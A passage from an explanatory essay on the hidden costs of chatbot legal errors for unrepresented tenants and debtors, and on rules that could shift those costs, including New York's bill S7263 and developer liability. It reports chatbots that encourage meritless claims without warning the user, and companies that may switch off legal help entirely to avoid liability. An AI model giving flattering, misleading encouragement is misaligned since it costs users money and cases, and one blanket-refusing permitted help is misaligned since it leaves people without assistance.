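Courts and opponents bear much of the cost of an invented citation because they look it up, but nobody does a similar check when someone misses a deadline. If Ana relies on the chatbot's 20-day figure, her landlord wins sooner and more cheaply than in a contested case, and the court does not have to hold a hearing. Ana loses her home and may never realize that the chatbot made an error, though she is best placed to report it.

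A defense that nobody raises goes unnoticed in the same way. A judge normally decides a dispute on the arguments and facts the two sides present. If a debtor's chatbot never asks when the last payment was, and the debtor doesn't know that the time limit for suing has passed, the judgment will look like any other. An appeal may not help, because appeal courts usually won't consider points that nobody made at trial. Al-Hamim, for example, mentioned his allergies too late for the appeal court to consider them.

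Court statistics can improve while these losses occur. Suppose 1,000 people face debt suits. Without AI, 60 would respond and 940 would lose by default, the rate researchers found in Los Angeles. Chatbots prompt 30 of the 940 to respond, but they also give 10 of the 60 a wrong deadline, and those 10 miss the real one. Defaults fall from 940 to 920, so the average outcome improves. But ten people have lost cases they would have contested, and nobody could identify them among the 920.

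No published court decision or news report appears to document a default judgment caused by a chatbot's wrong deadline. We can't conclude much from that, because such cases may be rare, if people usually notice the date on the summons, or common but hard to find. One of the closest documented examples is the British woman who thought she had nine claims when only one was feasible, and we know about her only because advisers reviewed what AI had told her.

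Harm from bad AI advice can be easier to trace in medicine than in law. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's bad medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Whether or not he is right, he has a diagnosis and a date, and doctors can say what earlier treatment might have done. A tenant who defaulted has only a judgment, which does not record why the tenant defaulted.

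Misplaced encouragement is another error that usually goes unrecorded. A badly governed chatbot "never says to an unrepresented party, 'This claim has no merit'", according to a warning in the Law Gazette. Nippon describes this behavior in its account of Dela Torre, though "never" is surely too strong. The user loses filing fees and months of effort and turns down settlement offers, while the court records an ordinary dismissal.

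An uncaught error can hurt the user's opponent instead of the user. A landlord without a lawyer might give in to a tenant who confidently misdescribes a real case, and the Quebec landlord's mistranslation put his tenant at risk. But the user's opponent in a debt or eviction case usually has a lawyer, who is likely to notice an error that hurts their client and has no duty to correct one that helps.

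### Rules that would move the cost

Judges and legislators have several ways to make somebody else pay, or to make the same people pay more.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who would pay more |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier sanctions | Judges already have the power and have used it more since December 2025 | People who file false citations |
| Disclosure duties | Some US courts require certificates; English safeguards were still proposals in November | Everyone who files, mostly in time |
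| New York's chatbot bill | Not enacted; sent to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5 | Whoever runs the chatbot |
| Developer liability | Nippon's suit was pending in October | AI developers |

Heavier sanctions would reimburse more of what opponents spend, at least when the litigant has money. They would do less to prevent errors, because many unrepresented people don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and whatever their size, they would do nothing about missed deadlines. The most serious objection is that fear of a fine could stop a tenant from answering a lawsuit at all, and a default would cost the tenant far more than the fine. Judges can reduce that risk by warning people first and reserving large awards for those who carry on, as the man suing Verisign did.

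Some American courts ban AI for both lawyers and unrepresented people, while others make filers certify that they have checked their papers, according to Bloomberg Government. A lawyer with Westlaw can do this in a few minutes. An unrepresented tenant may be unable to certify honestly, because free databases lack many real cases, and a false certificate could become a second offense.

In England, a party can ask an employment tribunal to order an opponent to reveal how they used AI. The tribunal will ask whether the information is necessary to dispose of the case fairly. *AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, predicts that tribunals will look unfavorably on a bare "Did you use ChatGPT?" Proposed safeguards for court documents raise a similar difficulty because lawyers don't know when AI has "influenced" a witness's evidence, and even routine research might count,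 according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. Now that AI is built into ordinary software, a duty that broad would cover almost everybody and give the judge very little information, and none about whether the law in the document is right.

Disclosure can also expose a person's private thinking. Opponents have begun asking for the questions people typed into chatbots, which may not match their court papers. Two federal judges reached different results in February 2026. One in New York ruled that a defendant couldn't keep his conversations with Claude about his defense private, because Claude is not a lawyer and no lawyer had told him to use it. One in Michigan protected a woman's ChatGPT records because she was representing herself and the records were part of her preparation.

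A complete ban on AI in court papers would be simpler. Nockolds' *Will Employment Tribunals Ban The Use Of AI?* describes an Australian decision that prohibited parties from using it, and reports that British employment tribunals have not gone that far. A ban would spare judges some very long documents, but it would also penalize people who used a chatbot only to turn a muddled story into clear English.

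As first drafted, New York's bill S7263 would bar the owner or operator of a chatbot from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for their actual losses, and could recover legal fees if the violation was willful. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defense. A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in February 2026, StateScoop reports. Senators amended it on May 26 and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, while the Assembly's version had reached its third reading, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Neither chamber had passed it by then, and sponsors will have to start again in January if it isn't enacted this year.

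A New York State Bar Association committee supports the bill with reservations in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which represents the committee's view and not the whole association's. The members agree that unregulated chatbots can mislead and harm the public. But the bill also covers fields such as land surveying and interior design, and they would prefer to begin with the professions where mistakes do the most damage. Several other states have started with mental health.

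Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, argued against the bill before the May amendment in Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). A chatbot could break the bill without ever claiming to be a lawyer, although supporters present it as a ban on impersonating professionals. Companies would probably respond by switching off anything close to legal help. Roberts thinks the burden "would fall hardest on pro se litigants", while lawyers would gain from losing a cheap competitor.

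He also objects that the bill exempts developers who license their models to others. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reads the definition the same way. OpenAI would presumably still be liable for ChatGPT, which it runs itself. But if a small nonprofit built a tenants' chatbot on OpenAI's model, the nonprofit could be liable and OpenAI might not be. The bill could therefore discourage the careful, specialized tools that have the best accuracy records.

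The right to sue is also weak because the people who suffer most from uncaught errors can't use it. A tenant would have to discover that the chatbot's answer was wrong, prove that it caused the loss, and probably find a lawyer.

How much a ban would take away depends on what people would do without the chatbot. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE, which had tried to charge him over a defunct electricity meter. Few lawyers would take a dispute like that for a fee he could justify. But he is better educated than most people in debt court. Under the bill, Ana's chatbot could refuse to discuss her case and she could give up, in which case she would lose the home. It could also refuse but send her to the court's self-help center in time,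 which would leave her better off than with the 20-day answer.

Roberts would prefer a narrow law against chatbots that falsely claim to have a license or a human reviewer. That would preserve access, but it wouldn't help Ana, whose chatbot made neither claim.

**Developer liability** could instead focus on product design. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the failure in Dela Torre's case came from the system's design and had little to do with hallucination, because nothing in the system separated giving legal information from practicing law. A court might then ask whether a company had built in reasonable safeguards, such as looking up every case before citing it, or asking how the papers arrived before calculating a deadline. A company that left them out would pay, and it is better placed than a tenant to prevent the error. The objection to the New York bill applies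 here too, because a developer facing large damages may find it cheaper to refuse legal questions than to answer them well. A duty to take reasonable care would give it less reason to refuse than liability for every wrong answer.

In November 2026, an English High Court judge shifted the cost in a more modest way, by letting successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had paid to subscribe to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). English courts usually make the loser pay the winner's costs. The ruling could make a better tool than a free chatbot affordable for someone with a strong case. But they have to pay for the subscription first and get the money back only if they win, which is little use to a tenant who is already behind on the rent.
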